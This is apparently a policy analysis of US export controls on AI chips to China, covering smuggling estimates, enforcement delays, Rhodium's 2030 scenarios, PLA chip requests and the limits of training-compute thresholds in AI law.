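Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. That would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips, at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each including cooling and networking.

Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so servers that go through a third country can create the difference. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell, but those that came through Indonesia and Malaysia had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests AI hardware. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade visible in public statistics was worth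 about $11 billion or more in 2026. They sell more detailed data on this trade, so they have an interest in drawing attention to it, but the prices are hard to explain if the servers aren't AI hardware.

Enforcement can be slow. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, because it suspected the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It didn't put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the department. But the Commerce and Justice departments described a continuing investigation, with site visits in 2025 and then a criminal inquiry, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have held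 back to protect relations with China.

Political caution has also delayed a rule that would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) puts it off until at least 10 January 2027. Until then, a blacklisted company may be able to buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. Nanos and colleagues point out another gap: Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

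Fear of punishment can work faster than licensing, though. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects.

### Two scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group estimates how much computing power the United States would have compared with Chinese firms in two scenarios. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

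| Policy | American lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if China's chip production stays weak | Lead in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030, China's own chip production affects the lead at least as much as American policy does. If production stays weak, strict controls more than triple the lead, from 5 times to 17. But if strict controls caused production to grow strongly, and allowing sales would have kept it weak, the lead would be 5 times under either policy. Strict controls would then have increased the lead in the late 2020s, but not in 2030.

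Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and quarrels among Trump's advisers will probably lead to a policy between the two. Both scenarios assume that Washington stops chip smuggling and unregulated chip renting, which it has not yet managed to do.

A lead in chips doesn't translate directly into a lead in models. Pruet and colleagues put the growth in computing power used for training at more than ten billion times in the roughly 16 years since 2010, or a little over four times a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of its rival's computing power would be about 16 months behind, and a country with a twelfth would be about 21 months behind. Strict controls would therefore add only about five months to the lag in 2027.

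Even this probably overstates the delay. The strict scenario starts from a sixfold lead, which by the same arithmetic would put Chinese models 15 months behind, yet they trail by only four to seven months. Distillation and efficient designs each explain part of the difference. One such design is DeepSeek's method of reducing the computing and memory a model needs to relate the parts of a long text, which Chan notes that other Chinese laboratories have adopted.

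*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a Rhodium study of the whole industry, finds that the G7 and its partners dominate chips and cloud computing, but that the two sides are level in models. The advantage in computing, the main input, has so far carried over only partly to the models themselves.

### What the PLA does with American chips

The PLA's requests show that American chips help it in two ways. It adopts models such as DeepSeek's, which Chinese companies trained on American-designed chips, and it tries to get the chips for itself. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

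Some of the quantities were small. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to model how objects appear to radar-like and infrared sensors. In July 2025 another buyer asked for one server with H20s to run simulations. A third wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. If a core-hour means one hour on one ordinary processor core, that is about 1,140 cores running for a year, or perhaps ten to twenty servers.

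Nvidia's Huang says that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them. The requests show that some PLA units want them, though many others insist on Chinese technology. McFaul and Bresnick can't tell from the requests how many American chips the PLA uses. They conclude that limits on chips would also slow the PLA indirectly, by holding back the commercial laboratories whose models it adopts.

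### What the limits can reach

Export controls on AI chips rely on a lead in general-purpose AI being usable in other fields. The evidence for this is strongest in hacking, where general programming skill seems to carry over and a delay of a few months can be decisive. AI systems that analyze sonar or drone video need their own data, and a shortage of chips for language models would hold them back much less.

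Adaptation needs so little computing power that the controls barely affect it. The table compares the sixteen H100s with the 758 that a foreign data centre can provide without a licence, assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed. H100s and H200s calculate equally fast.

| Job | Operations | Time on 16 chips | Time on 758 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 50-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 3 × 10^19 | 80 minutes | under 2 minutes |
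| Pretraining BloombergGPT | 2.4 × 10^23 | 14 months | 9 days |
| A training run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 500 years | 10.6 years |

A PLA laboratory with sixteen smuggled chips could adapt a downloaded model within a few hours, but it could not pretrain a leading one. Inspectors are unlikely to find sixteen chips. A data centre with 100,000 is easier to detect because it needs a power supply that is hard to hide.

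Large-scale use also takes many chips, but an army's needs are modest compared with an economy's. If 500,000 PLA staff, about as many as the Pentagon's frequent users, each put 2 million tokens a day through a 50-billion-parameter model, they would need 10^23 operations a day, at about two operations per parameter for each token. About 6,000 H100s could do that at 20 per cent of their top speed. China could supply the same computing power with chips it makes itself if it gave the army priority. A shortage would more strongly affect companies with hundreds of millions of customers, or a laboratory that wanted thousands of agents searching for software flaws around the clock.

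Chip rules have little effect on absorption. They can't stop the PLA from training officers or connecting its databases, and a delay at the frontier may even give it time to make better use of the models it has. The rules are meant to protect exclusivity, but they can do so only for models that nobody has trained yet. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them without buying a chip.

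### Self-reliance and lost sales

Opponents such as Huang argue that the controls hasten China's self-reliance and cost American companies revenue. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* suggests that shortages encourage efficiency, citing DeepSeek's R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 without the most advanced chips. But it also reports the fear that American companies will finance their own replacement if they sell chips to China.

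China's leaders already want self-reliance, regardless of US policy. They have told Chinese AI laboratories to use fewer foreign chips even as the United States has offered to sell more. An efficient method also helps American developers who copy it, and they have more chips to use it on.

So far, Chinese factories have not come close to replacing Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumes that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will produce two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei would still provide only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because its manufacturer lacks the equipment to make better chips. David Feith cites an estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of American production in 2026. Rhodium's strong-growth scenario would need a major breakthrough in Chinese manufacturing, which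 is possible by 2030 but hasn't happened yet.

These numbers also weaken the argument that American sales would only take customers from Huawei. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its newest chip, the ratio would fall below 4. If those sales only replaced Huawei's chips, the ratio would hardly change. The estimate of 31 is higher than Rhodium's figure because it counts only chips added in 2026 and assumes no smuggling, while Rhodium counts everything installed.

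Export controls cost Nvidia revenue, but less while chips are scarce, because it can sell them to other buyers. The loss would grow if demand elsewhere fell. China could also retaliate, and Goujon and colleagues rate it as dominant in critical raw materials.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes China's progress to talent, loopholes and distillation. That claim is hard to test, because any Chinese success can be attributed to another loophole. A lasting slowdown in Chinese releases, now that the rental gap has mostly closed, would be better evidence. Moonshot forecasts a year or more between major models if it loses its overseas computing, and observers could check that forecast against its release dates.

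### Training-compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to determine which models they regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26. Neither threshold is specific to a field, because both laws use compute as a sign of general ability.

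A compute threshold is a reasonable first filter, since Ruan and colleagues found that general scores rise steadily with training compute. A regulator can also estimate compute before a model exists, when there are no test results yet. Only a few developers can afford training runs above the threshold, so small companies avoid the paperwork.

A threshold on training compute doesn't show which dangerous skills a model has. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks, which would barely change the count of operations. A distilled model can gain skills that took another developer far more compute to produce. The count also leaves out the compute a model uses when it reasons for longer before answering.

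Fine-tuning causes the same difficulty for European rules as for chip controls. Under guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the change used more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuning job in the table takes about 1/8,000 of the compute Bloomberg used for pretraining, so someone could restore the hacking skill that Moonshot removed without coming near that limit.

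The United States briefly had a rule on the models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models and created a worldwide licensing system for chips. It did not cover open weights, so it would not have stopped anyone from downloading DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models. The bureau never enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed it.

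Thresholds would be more useful if regulators used them only to choose which models to test and based any restrictions on the results. Regulators would also have to test some models below the threshold, especially those distilled from a stronger model or trained for hacking or biology.
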